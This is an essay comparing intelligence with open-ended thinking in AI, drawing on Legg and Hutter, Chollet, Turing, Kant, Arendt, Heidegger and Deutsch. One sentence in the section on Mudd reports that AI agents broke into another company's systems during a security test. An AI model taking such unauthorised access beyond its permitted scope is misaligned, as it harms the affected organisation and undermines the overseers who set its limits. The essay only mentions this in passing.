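# Whether AI Systems Can Think: Open-Ended Thinking and Intelligence Compared

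## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine thinks

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a machine can think, and computer scientists have debated the question since about 1950. People often treat it as the same question as whether a machine can be intelligent, but some philosophers and scientists distinguish the two. They define intelligence as skill at reaching goals, or at learning how to reach them. They use "thinking" to mean something harder to measure, in which a mind raises its own questions, arrives at ideas that nobody supplied and concerns itself with what things mean. By these definitions, a machine could be highly intelligent without thinking at all.

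A hospital rota shows the difference between intelligence and open-ended thinking. Suppose an outpatient clinic has twelve doctors, a long queue and fixed rules about working hours, rest after night shifts and which treatments need two nurses. The manager uses a program to look for the rota with the shortest average wait. It searches millions of rotas that follow the rules and finds one that cuts the wait from fifty minutes to thirty, which no human planner at the clinic could have managed. Most people would agree that this is intelligent in some sense.

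Then a doctor looks at the figures and asks whether waiting time is the right thing to measure. Waits fell partly because the new rota packs in short appointments, and patients with complicated illnesses now leave with half their questions unasked and come back a week later. A nurse notices that many people in the queue have stable long-term conditions and come only because they have an appointment booked, so she proposes that they take readings at home and visit when the readings change. That removes half the queue, which no rota could have done, because every rota the program could choose took the appointments as fixed. The doctor and the nurse, meanwhile, might be hopeless at drawing up rotas. The answer to either "Is it intelligent?" or "Does it think?" can therefore be yes when the answer to the other is no.

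### Two definitions of intelligence

Researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, but work in AI often starts from the definition in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condenses a large collection of expert definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. Not every machine can be told its goal in words, so Legg and Hutter use a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action and that shows how well it is doing. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward, has the same set-up. In the clinic, the program is the agent, publishing a rota is an action, the day's log is the observation, and shorter waits bring a higher reward.

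Their formula turns the sentence into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including its rule for handing out reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
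- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's "universal intelligence".

K can be approximated but not computed exactly, so the formula is a definition and not yet a test. It can still rank some simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and picks the best one nine times in ten. The clinic's rota program would do as badly as Deep Blue.

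The weighting is disputable because it builds in Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. The weighting matters because even the shortest description of a real hospital is enormous, so the hospital counts for practically nothing next to a toy game. A machine that ran hospitals superbly and did nothing else would therefore score close to zero.

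The AI researcher François Chollet has a different complaint, about skill. As Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. When a person plays chess well we can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. The same inference fails for a machine that somebody built to play it. So he defines intelligence as efficiency: how well a learner turns what it already has, and what it experiences, into new skills. In outline:

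intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of (skill × generalization) ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Generalization is how much the test differs from the practice, measured by how much of the simplest program that succeeds in practice one would have to rewrite for it to succeed in the test. A task that requires no rewriting contributes nothing. Priors are the share of the solution the system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives along the way. Each task is also weighted by how much the evaluators value it.

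Two rota programs might both reach a thirty-minute wait, one after practising on ten years of the clinic's own records and the other after practising on a single month from a clinic across town. If they began with the same built-in knowledge, the second scores much higher on Chollet's measure, although the rotas are equally good. Once a program has stopped learning, it has skill but no intelligence in his sense, because the intelligence lay in the process that produced it. He also rejects a single absolute scale for all possible minds, and would measure machines over the range of tasks that matter to humans.

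He does not claim that his definition is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, seems largely right to doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skills, and to accept that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

More important for the question of thinking, both definitions assume that somebody or something else supplies the goal. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective at all, then drop the possibility because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. Chollet assumes that his learner, an intelligent system (IS), aims at high scores, and adds, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal." These decisions are sensible for engineers, but they leave out what the doctor did.

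### Three marks of open-ended thinking

Open-ended thinking is mental activity without a fixed goal. A working definition can use three criteria: having new ideas, posing one's own problems, and being concerned with meaning.

An idea is new, in the sense relevant here, when it lies outside the space of options the system was given. The nurse's home readings, for example, were not among the legal rotas. An essay in the magazine Aeon calls this "free thinking", the ability to reconceive what is possible instead of searching through existing options. But it is hard to decide where the space of options ends. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an idealised learner that considers every possible program that could have generated its data and favours the shorter ones. (The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula follow the same idea.) For that learner, nothing computable lies outside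 the space. The Aeon essay replies that such programs can't be separated into concepts like "water" or "planet", so the method skips the hard work of deciding how to represent a problem.

A similar puzzle arises with any machine that can print arbitrary text, since the nurse's proposal is one of the strings it could print. The sensible comparison is with the options that the problem statement and the machine's training had already made available. People will disagree about which options those are, and not always because they disagree about the machine.

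The doctor formed and revised her own problem when she questioned the measure. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that general intelligence starts with identifying problems, well before anyone solves them. But a system can form and revise its own problems to different degrees. If the manager had told the program to improve patients' health, replacing waiting time with a better measure would only have changed the program's means. Legg and Hutter make a related point about animals. A dog working for treats has a fixed goal in a narrow sense and a flexible one in a broad sense, because the trainer can reward any trick. Humans also start from needs they did not choose. We can ask how many of its goals a system can question, and who set the rest.

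A concern with meaning goes beyond whether an answer is correct. A staff rota is correct if it breaks no rules and the arithmetic holds, but that does not establish what a wait means to a patient. Waiting forty minutes is a nuisance for somebody with a sprained wrist and far more distressing for somebody expecting a biopsy result. An average waiting time does not show this difference.

This is the hardest mark to test. Legg and Hutter hold that understanding matters only so far as it changes measurable performance, and they doubt that anyone could define an understanding with no measurable effects. A partial reply is that a score covers only what somebody chose to score. Chollet warns that optimising a single metric invites shortcuts in everything the metric leaves out. He cites Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, where winning models are often too specialised to use on the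 real problem. At the clinic, somebody has to notice when shorter waits no longer go with better care, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some grasp of what the number was supposed to stand for.

The marks can occur separately. A program with strict orders to cut waits might invent the home-readings scheme, which would be a new idea that serves somebody else's goal. A manager might pick missed diagnoses from a standard list of indicators and aim to reduce those instead of waiting time, which would revise the goal without a new idea. A receptionist might read a year of complaints and come to understand what waiting is like for the people who wrote them, without changing anything.

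How much thinking differs from intelligence depends on which feature we treat as the mark of thinking. Legg and Hutter say that creativity, suitably defined, would help an agent adapt to challenging environments, so a new idea that increases an agent's reward already raises its score on Υ, their measure of intelligence. An agent that asks whether the reward is worth having fits their definition much less well.

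### Turing's imitation game

The best-known attempt to make the question answerable avoids all of this by replacing the question with a game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) opened with "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a page. He remarked that settling it by looking at how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to running an opinion poll. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

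The questions can be about almost anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The sample answer to the sum comes after a thirty-second pause and is wrong by 100, perhaps on purpose.

Turing set aside the body, since he saw no point in penalising a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. He also set aside how the machine produces its answers. He raised an objection that he called "a very strong one": a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could lose the imitation game. He replied that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine plays well. This makes the test one-sided, because failing it is little evidence that a machine cannot think.

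The game also fits the three marks only loosely. The interrogator chooses the topics, and the rules set the machine's aim, which is to pass for a person. A thoughtful reply to a question about waiting times would not show whether the machine would ever have raised the subject itself.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) suggests that Turing took thinking and intelligence to be more or less the same, since his question was about thinking and his title was about intelligence. Rapaport also denies that there is a single Turing test. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary user who accepts a chatbot's reply as a person's has in effect passed it, while an expert who knows how to expose its weaknesses may fail the same system. This helps explain why researchers still disagree about whether current systems have passed.

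Whether a machine has conscious experience is another question. It asks whether there is anything it is like to be that machine, whether it feels pain or sees red the way people do. Such experience is not part of any of the three marks. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had insisted that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet from emotions it has felt. Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that nobody can verify other people's feelings either, and that he could answer his question without first solving the mysteries of consciousness. Thinking and consciousness may not be fully separate, however. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that several theories about the function of consciousness imply particular cognitive abilities. If one of those theories is right, some kinds of thinking may come with consciousness.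 Some writers also count grasping concepts as a form of consciousness, which is close to the mark of meaning. Still, one can ask whether a system forms its own problems without knowing whether it feels anything.

### How language models and reasoning models work

Most of the current debate concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feed the network a passage and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. They then adjust all the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. They repeat this over a vast collection of text. The network learns whatever helps it predict the next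 token, including rules of grammar and facts of history that nobody programmed in.

That stage, called pre-training, produces a network that continues text. Developers then usually train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing with more questions.

A user supplies some text, and the network computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The parameters do not change. A model can pick up a new rule or word from the text in front of it, which researchers call in-context learning, but this lasts only as long as that text stays in view. The Aeon essay emphasizes this division between training and use, and concludes that language models do not go on learning as people do. Developers can partly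 work around this by saving notes and feeding them back in later.

Developers train reasoning models further by trial and reward. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics and coding. The model writes many attempts at each problem, with intermediate steps, and the program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in those attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to break problems into parts, check its own results and abandon approaches that fail, although nobody programmed it to do so. This is the set-up in Legg and Hutter's definition, with developers deciding what earns the reward.

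Such a model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Each token in the trace becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer trace lets the model use more computation on a harder problem. Developers can also connect the model to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and let it work in a loop where the result of each action comes back to it as more text.

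A reasoning model with the clinic's data could write a scheduling program, run it and fix the errors. It might well add, without being asked, that average waiting time is a poor measure of care. Doctors and managers have often made that point in the kind of text these models learn from, so we cannot tell from the remark alone whether the model formed the problem itself or repeated it.

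## Thinking as the search for meaning: Kant, Arendt and Heidegger

Someone who says that average waiting time is a poor measure of hospital care may be looking for a better measure, in which case she is still solving a problem. Or she may be wondering what a hospital owes the frightened people it keeps waiting, which no measure could settle. Several philosophers in the German tradition hold that the second activity differs in kind from the first, and they reserve the word "thinking" for it. If they are right, machines could keep getting better at solving problems without coming any closer to thinking.

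Plato made an early version of this distinction when he separated *dianoia*, which reasons from assumptions without questioning them, as geometers do, from *noesis*, which goes back from assumptions to a first principle. The modern versions start with Immanuel Kant (1724–1804).

### Kant's two distinctions

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant separated understanding from reason. With understanding (*Verstand*), we apply concepts to what we sense. It lets us take a spark and a fire as cause and effect, and it gives us knowledge that experience can confirm or correct. With reason (*Vernunft*), we look for the explanation behind each explanation. For example, a clinic's queue may have grown because local doctors referred more patients, and they may have done so because the town's population had aged. Anyone who keeps tracing explanations back eventually asks about the whole series,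 such as whether the world had a beginning or whether anything in it happens freely. Kant argued that no possible observation answers such questions and that people cannot help asking them. He thought they could still be useful. Nobody can observe nature as one complete system, for instance, but the idea that it is one leads scientists to look for deeper laws.

His second distinction, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), concerns the ability to see a particular thing as a case of something general. In determining judgement we already have the rule and decide whether the case falls under it. A nurse who knows what temperature counts as a fever reads the thermometer and judges in this way. In reflecting judgement we have only the case and must find the rule. A doctor who sees six patients with a combination of symptoms that matches no known disease has to work out what, if anything, they have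 in common. Kant's own main examples were beauty and living things. When we call a poem beautiful we expect others to agree, although no list of features would prove us right. (He also argued that rules cannot fully govern their own application, which later critics of AI took up.)

Unpopular Front's *Reason v. Rule* applies the second distinction to AI, using taste as its example. A designer who applies simplicity as a rule can easily produce something barren, even though people often name simplicity as a mark of good taste. The essay concludes that AI may have technique but cannot have the practical wisdom that comes from long experience of particular cases.

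Machine learning makes this distinction less clear-cut. A neural network learns to recognise tumours from examples, without being given the rule, and training adjusts it until it does well on new ones. This looks more like finding a rule than applying one. A Kantian can answer that developers do supply a rule, since they decide in advance what counts as success, whereas a person judging a poem must also work out what a good answer would be. That is a fair reply for poems, but the doctor with the six patients has a standard too, because a good grouping will predict who gets worse and which treatment helps. The distinction separates people from learning machines most clearly in cases like beauty, where no later event shows who was right.

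According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), Hui, whose book *Kant Machine* came out in 2026, rejects the assumption that larger datasets will automatically produce more knowing machines. He refers to "Funes the Memorious", Jorge Luis Borges's story about a man who forgets nothing and can hardly form a general idea. The story is a good warning about memory, but a network that only memorised would fail on the unfamiliar examples that developers routinely use to test it.

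### Arendt on truth and meaning

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) built on Kant's first distinction in her unfinished book *The Life of the Mind*. She translates *Verstand* as "intellect" and assigns cognition, or finding out what is the case, to the intellect and thinking to reason. She believed Kant and his successors were wrong to expect reason to produce the same kind of results as the intellect, with the same certainty. She wrote that "truth and meaning are not the same" (quoted in The Marginalian's *The Life of the Mind*).

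In cognition we look for truth, which Arendt takes to be whatever our senses or our brains compel us to admit. Someone who reads a thermometer, for example, has to accept the reading. The answers also accumulate, so each generation starts with more knowledge than the last. When we think, we take for granted that a thing exists and ask what it means for it to be. Evidence doesn't force any particular answer on us, and no answer settles the question for good, which is why Arendt says that thinking leaves nothing behind. A pathologist can establish why a man died. The man's daughter may ask for decades what his death means for the way she lives, and it would not be a failure if she never reached a final answer.

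Arendt also held that people can be intelligent without thinking. She had reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the Nazi death camps, and his thoughtlessness struck her more than any wickedness did. She concluded that absence of thought is not stupidity and "can be found in highly intelligent people". In *The Human Condition* (1958), she remarked that computers proved only that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had been wrong to treat reckoning with consequences as the highest human capacity.

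Arendt does give thinking a part in science, but as a means. The Marginalian quotes her as saying that somebody must first decide what is worth knowing, and that this decision "cannot be scientific". She adds that people who lost the appetite for meaning would probably stop asking answerable questions as well. The doctor at the clinic, for example, had to ask whether waiting time mattered before anyone could sensibly measure it. But if thinking settles what a science investigates, then the science is partly a product of thinking, which is hard to reconcile with Arendt's claim that thinking leaves nothing behind.

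Kant did not separate the two activities so sharply. The Hungarian philosopher Ágnes Heller, in *Open Letter to Hannah Arendt on Thinking*, points to a passage Arendt liked to cite, where Kant gives three maxims: think for yourself, think in the place of others, and think consistently. He calls them maxims of common understanding, so he evidently believed the understanding thinks. Arendt knew Kant was an uncertain ally and complained that he kept comparing thinking with knowledge. The sociologist Liah Greenfeld (2017), in *The Life of the Mind of Hannah Arendt*, asks why we should believe anybody's mind works as Arendt describes if even Kant did not think his did.

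### Heidegger on why science does not think

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), who had been Arendt's teacher, made his own distinction between calculative and meditative thinking in a 1955 speech in his home town of Messkirch. In calculative thinking, we plan, organise and investigate, taking certain conditions as given and working out how to get a desired result from them. This need not involve numbers or computers, so a charity planning a campaign is calculating too. In meditative thinking, we stay with a thing and ask what it means. Heidegger's example was atomic energy. Engineers and governments were asking how to produce and control it, and he wanted his audience to ask what had happened to people who now saw nature as one enormous filling station. He said that we need both kinds of thinking, and that the danger lay in coming to accept calculation as the only one. He added that meditative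 thinking takes practice, but anyone can do it, beginning with whatever is close at hand.

Heidegger's best-known remark about thinking, that science does not think, comes from the lectures *What Is Called Thinking?* (1951–52). He insisted that he did not mean it as an insult. Each science takes the basic concepts of its field for granted, and it makes progress because it does so. Historians can use their methods to find out when a war began, but not what history is. Similarly, a statistician at the clinic can establish which changes shorten the queue, but cannot use statistics to determine what health is or why it matters.

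Arendt repeated Heidegger's remark, but Heller thinks she meant something quite different by it. On Heller's reading, Heidegger meant that scientific knowledge accumulates while everyone who thinks has to start afresh, so individual scientists can still think like anybody else. Arendt meant that scientists do not think while they are solving problems. Heidegger's claim is much easier to defend. In lectures from the 1930s, he had praised the physicists Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg for thinking philosophically, and said that only this allowed them to ask new questions.

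Even Heidegger's version draws the border too sharply. To work out special relativity, Albert Einstein had to ask what it means to say that two distant events happen at the same time. Heidegger thought that such questions about the basic concepts of physics lay beyond scientific method, but Einstein asked this one to solve a problem in physics, and it led to a new theory. If asking it counts as thinking, then thinking can produce substantial results.

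### Three arguments about machines

In *Non-things* (2021), the Korean-born philosopher Byung-Chul Han applies Heidegger's view to AI. He takes from Heidegger the idea that a mood opens up the world to us before we form any concepts. Han argues that thinking starts when something grips us and gives us goosebumps, and that AI cannot think because it cannot get goosebumps. He adds that machines trained on large amounts of data find correlations but never reach a concept that would explain them. In his view, they also cannot break with what everybody already believes, because they calculate the future from the past. He says a thinker must be willing to play the idiot, and jokes that AI is too intelligent to do so.

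These claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can look inside a network for something that works like a concept, and they can check whether its output breaks with its training. Han was writing before ChatGPT existed, so his claim about correlations especially needs checking against newer systems. His claim about mood is harder to assess. He may well be right that human thinking begins with being moved, although most people can also remember working out something important without feeling moved. To conclude that nothing can think unless something moves it, he would need to show that mood is part of thinking itself and not just how thinking starts in animals like us.

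Soeffner (2023), in *Meaning–thinking–AI*, proposes a "Reverse Turing Test". Turing asked whether a machine could do what a thinking person does. Soeffner uses what machines can already do as evidence against theories that define thinking as those same abilities. Computers manipulate symbols according to rules, so thinking must involve more than that. Software monitors its own operations, which counts against definitions based on self-reflection, such as Descartes's. DALL-E, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, has no experience but produces the sort of representation that Kant attributed to the imagination.

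Soeffner defines thinking as organising, shaping and articulating *Sinn*, a German word that means "meaning" and "sense" but also covers the five senses, the mind, desire, direction and purpose. A creature must therefore have *Sinn* before it can think. A baby's babbling already carries feeling and melody, and the child later learns to fit words to situations that matter to it. A computer starts with signs and never connects them to such situations. Soeffner notes that a self-driving car will not change how it drives to suit the music. Still, he doesn't want to dismiss what such machines do as nothing, so he calls it "not not thinking".

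The reverse test works only for someone who already knows that the machine does not think. If a philosopher defines thinking as reasoning in words, and a language model then reasons in words, Soeffner concludes that the definition was too weak. The philosopher could just as well conclude that the model thinks, and the test gives no way to decide between them. Soeffner decides by assuming that AI has no conscious experience. He may be right, but the test does not support that assumption. The example of the car has a similar weakness. If an engineer linked the stereo to the accelerator, Soeffner could reasonably reply that the car still felt nothing, but that would mean his conclusion never depended on how the car drove.

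Rüdiger Safranski, another German philosopher, relies on much the same premise. In *Die vierte Kränkung* ("the fourth blow") he argues that spirit, or *Geist*, makes people special, and that they were wrong to think intelligence did. Mint's *AI versus German philosophers* (2026) summarises the contrast: AI may be intelligent, but it is not conscious and has no interior world.

### Mudd, Hume and the choice of ends

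In a 2026 Aeon essay, separate from the one on "free thinking", the philosophy professor Sasha Mudd makes a case that depends less on experience. Science and Culture Today quotes its opening scene, in which a celebrated computer scientist tells a packed lecture that language models optimise and improve with experience, and that this is intelligence. Mudd recognised an argument from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", meaning that our desires set our ends and reason finds the means.

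1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021) illustrates Hume's view that reason cannot conflict with desire, using the example of someone who wants a slice of cake but knows it is unhealthy. Most people would describe this person as torn between desire and reason. On Hume's account, the conflict is between two desires, one for the cake and one to stay well, and the person can use reason only to work out what eating the cake will do.

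In Mudd's summary of Kant, we can also use reason to judge whether an end is worthy of us. This means asking whether anyone could justify it, whether one can will it without contradiction, and whether pursuing it treats other people as persons or as tools. She connects this with freedom. Earlier states determine what a mechanical being does, whereas a rational being can imagine something that does not yet exist, such as a repaired friendship or a reformed law, and act to bring it about. An optimiser cannot do this, because somebody else has to give it a target. Mudd sees Hume's view returning in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test, as the evaluation group METR reported that August.

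Mudd is at least as worried about people. In an earlier column, she warned that AI tempts us to value intelligence only as a tool and to take shortcuts that weaken our ability to learn. In the new essay, she also fears that when software constantly predicts, nudges and serves people, they will lose confidence in asking which ends deserve their allegiance.

Mudd's contrast separates people from machines only if Kant was right about people. The philosopher Julian Baggini sides with Hume, holding that emotion does and should drive reason. In a commentary posted under the same title as Mudd's essay, *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, Downes (2026) praises her account of Kant and Hume but objects that she leaves out Hume's moral sense, which he counts among the passions. This omission matters because a person with a moral sense can criticise her own aims without the kind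 of reason Kant described, by setting one concern against another. On Hume's account, the doctor at the clinic may have questioned the waiting-time target simply because she cared about her patients and saw that it was not serving them.

Kant's account also gives less support for excluding machines than it first seems to. He wrote about rational beings in general, so they need not belong to our species, or to any. A language model can already apply his tests on request, checking whether everyone could follow a certain policy or whether the policy uses somebody as a tool. A Kantian will rightly reply that applying the test is different from being bound by the result, which brings the argument back to freedom. Kant mocked the idea that a mind is free merely because its own earlier states drive it. He compared this to the freedom of a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat that also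 moves by itself once wound up. But he accepted that human actions, considered as events in time, follow from earlier events just as strictly, and he saved human freedom by placing it beyond anything we can observe. So if engineers traced every step of a machine's reasoning and found only causes, they would not have shown that it lacked something people have.

### Whether thinking leaves anything behind

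Arendt's standard also makes it hard to tell whether a particular person thinks. We usually judge by results, such as a letter or a decision. If thinking has no results, neither a fine essay about death nor silence is evidence of whether someone has thought. Heller borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that a teacher can test a student who claims to know the history of the civil war and tell him that he does not. But if the student says he was thinking about the civil war, the teacher cannot reply "No, you weren't". She can say at most that he has not thought it through.

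When other people say they have been thinking, we generally believe them, because we know that we think and they are creatures like us. A language model may also say that it has been thinking about the civil war, but it learned to produce such sentences from human writing, so its report is much weaker evidence. This is a reason to doubt that the model thinks, but it isn't enough to conclude that it doesn't.

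Heller holds that thinking does leave things behind. It leaves thoughts, which she calls preliminary results because further thinking can always replace them, and over the years it forms a person's psychological, moral and intellectual character. An observer can look for both. Language models produce plenty of text that reads like thoughts, but a long conversation about grief does not by itself change a model's parameters, whereas twenty years with frightened patients usually changes a doctor's character. Arendt's criterion that thinking leaves nothing behind gives the wrong result here, because a chatbot that keeps nothing from its conversations meets it better than the doctor does.

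Her standard is just as hard to apply to ordinary people. Arendt wrote that we must be able to demand thinking from every sane person, "no matter how erudite or ignorant". But she also described the thinker as withdrawing from the world of appearances into what philosophers have always called the world of the few. Greenfeld argues that the book concerns only the few. Its volume on thinking has 62 index entries for Kant and one each for Locke and Hume, and it leaves out Einstein, who examined his own experience to answer the question of what thinking is.

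Heller would count far more as thinking, including wondering why a friend betrayed you and deciding what to cook tomorrow. Arendt had claimed that pure thinking is not about anything. Heller objects that Eichmann, Arendt's own example, failed to think about the extermination in which he was taking part, rather than failing at thinking without an object. This objection is hard to answer because the Eichmann trial was Arendt's reason for writing about thinking.

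Heller also rejects the idea that scientists proceed by logical steps towards a solution. She writes that nobody ever made a discovery that way, and that the description better suits an ape looking for a banana in a maze. If Arendt's standard does exclude scientists at work, then most physicists fail it too, and "AI does not think" becomes a much weaker claim than Han or Soeffner intends. Heller suggests a compromise modelled on Kant's ethics, that we should never use thinking only as a means but also value it as an end. On that view the same work can be both a means and an end, as Einstein's presumably was.

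### An argument or a definition

Greenfeld's more basic complaint is that Arendt never defines "meaning". Arendt describes meaning as what thought searches for, and thought as the appetite for meaning. Because these definitions are circular, nobody can contradict them or use them to find out whether a machine searches for meaning. Greenfeld suspects that Arendt usually has in mind the purpose of life, a question that religious believers do not find unanswerable. Committed nonbelievers, she says, also have an answer, that life has whatever meaning people give it.

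The complaint is largely fair, but part of Arendt's contrast between meaning and truth can be saved. We can call a question one of meaning if it would still be open once we knew all the facts. The daughter's question about her father's death meets this test, and so does the question of what a hospital owes to people who wait. The test identifies questions of meaning reasonably well, but it can't tell us which minds think, because a language model can write a hundred such questions in a minute, and Arendt cared about the need to ask them.

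Arendt's distinction therefore describes two activities without settling who or what can engage in them. Heller notes that Arendt breaches it herself by presenting the separation of meaning from truth as true. Drawing a conclusion about machines from the distinction requires a further premise. Han, Soeffner and Safranski add that meaning requires an inner life and that machines have none, but there is no agreed way to check whether machines have one. Mudd adds that machines always receive their ends from somebody else, which researchers can at least partly investigate by observing what a system does when nobody has given it a goal.

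## Thinking without a fixed goal: Deutsch, and Weinbaum and Veitas

Mudd's premise that machines always get their goals from somebody else holds for every program whose makers give it a score to maximise, but it may not hold for every possible program. The British physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, believes that a machine could think as people do, but that nobody will build one by training a program to meet an objective. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, argue that intelligence produces goals, among other things, so a definition of intelligence should not take a goal as given.

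Deutsch's confidence that machines can think comes from the theory of computation. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any physical object can. A brain is a physical object, so some program must exist that does what a brain does when it thinks. "I am a computer program," Deutsch tells the psychologist Steven Pinker in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. We don't know how to write such a program.

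### From copying to explaining

Deutsch uses "thinking" only for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, which means understanding what something is for or why it happens. His *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) begins with learning by imitation, a skill older than our species. Suppose a child watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and pack it with dry grass. Repeating the movements won't get the child far, because the next piece of wood has a different shape, and some of what the adult did, such as scratching an ear, had nothing to do with the task. The child has to guess that the adult is making fire, since a purpose can't be seen, and understand how each step helps.

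Most guesses are wrong at first, so the child also needs a way to correct them. One well-known method is Bayesian updating, which starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, P(E) is how likely the evidence was overall, and P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. Suppose the child has thought of only two purposes, a toy boat (70%) and an ornament (30%). Then the adult packs in the dry grass. That is unlikely either way, say 2% if the adult is making a boat and 1% if it is an ornament. The formula raises the probability of a boat to 82%. However long the child watches, the two probabilities will add up to 100%, so fire, which the child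 hasn't thought of, will never get any.

Deutsch concludes that Bayesian updating can only adjust existing guesses or choose among them. Solomonoff's idealised learner seems to avoid this limit because it starts with every computable hypothesis, including fire, but a complete list is useless to anyone who cannot find the right entry. In *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview by the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch points out that *On the Origin of Species* exists somewhere in the space of all possible books, and that Darwin could not have found it by looking through them. This is a good reply, but it applies only to the updating rule, not to every program that uses it. A programmer can add a component that invents hypotheses, and the dispute is then about whether that component is creative.

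His own answer comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. New knowledge starts as a conjecture, a guess that goes beyond the evidence, and people improve it by criticising it. Much of this criticism happens before any experiment. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Deutsch imagines an aeronautical engineer who wonders whether wings could be made of paper. The engineer can see what is wrong with the idea without building the plane. Criticism takes creativity as well, since someone has to think of the objection.

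Deutsch admits that nobody knows how creativity works, and he thinks nobody can define it, because a definition would set up a formal system and a creative mind can step outside any such system. He tells Naval that a program that knew only the standard axioms of arithmetic could never produce Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of those axioms. This is wrong as a statement about logic, because mathematicians can prove the theorem from those axioms. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the particular sentence that Gödel constructed, but that sentence is different from the theorem. Deutsch may mean that a program shuffling axioms would never have seen why the theorem was worth looking for, which is more plausible, though logic does not establish it.

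### The chess player who need not win

Deutsch explains what is wrong with a fixed objective by using chess. A typical position allows about thirty legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side already means some 700 million sequences. A chess engine has to find a path through this tree to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Turing designed the first chess program in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to the branches likely to lead there. (This is too neat as history, because engines also got better when computers got faster.)

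A thinking player could learn to win too. But she could also decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting continuation, try to win with an amusing arrangement of pieces, borrow an idea from music, or give up chess and invent another game. The engine plays well because its designers removed any chance that it would consider such options. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of a talk by Deutsch, therefore describes AI as the opposite kind of program from AGI. Making the engine stronger brings it no closer to being able to give up chess for something else.

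The example fits a language model much less well. A language model will suggest a new game, or prefer interesting moves to winning ones, if asked. Its developers did not remove those options. The remaining question from Deutsch's contrast is whether the model would ever choose them for reasons of its own.

Deutsch then generalises from chess. He accepts that a person trying to understand something is searching a space of ideas, but denies that the search has an objective fixed beforehand: "Objectives are ideas like any others". People invent, criticise and replace them as they search. It follows that nobody can write a specification for a thinking program. A developer would have to state in advance which output counts as correct for a given input, but the program is supposed to revise what counts as a good answer.

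Testing also becomes difficult. Deutsch objects to using the Turing test as a training target because he sees no reason to expect that a program is closer to being a person if it keeps a judge unsure for longer. He also thinks a thinker must be able to disobey, and asks how a school could test pupils for disobedience when the most disobedient might skip the exam. He concludes that developers who want a program that thinks will have to give up defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it.

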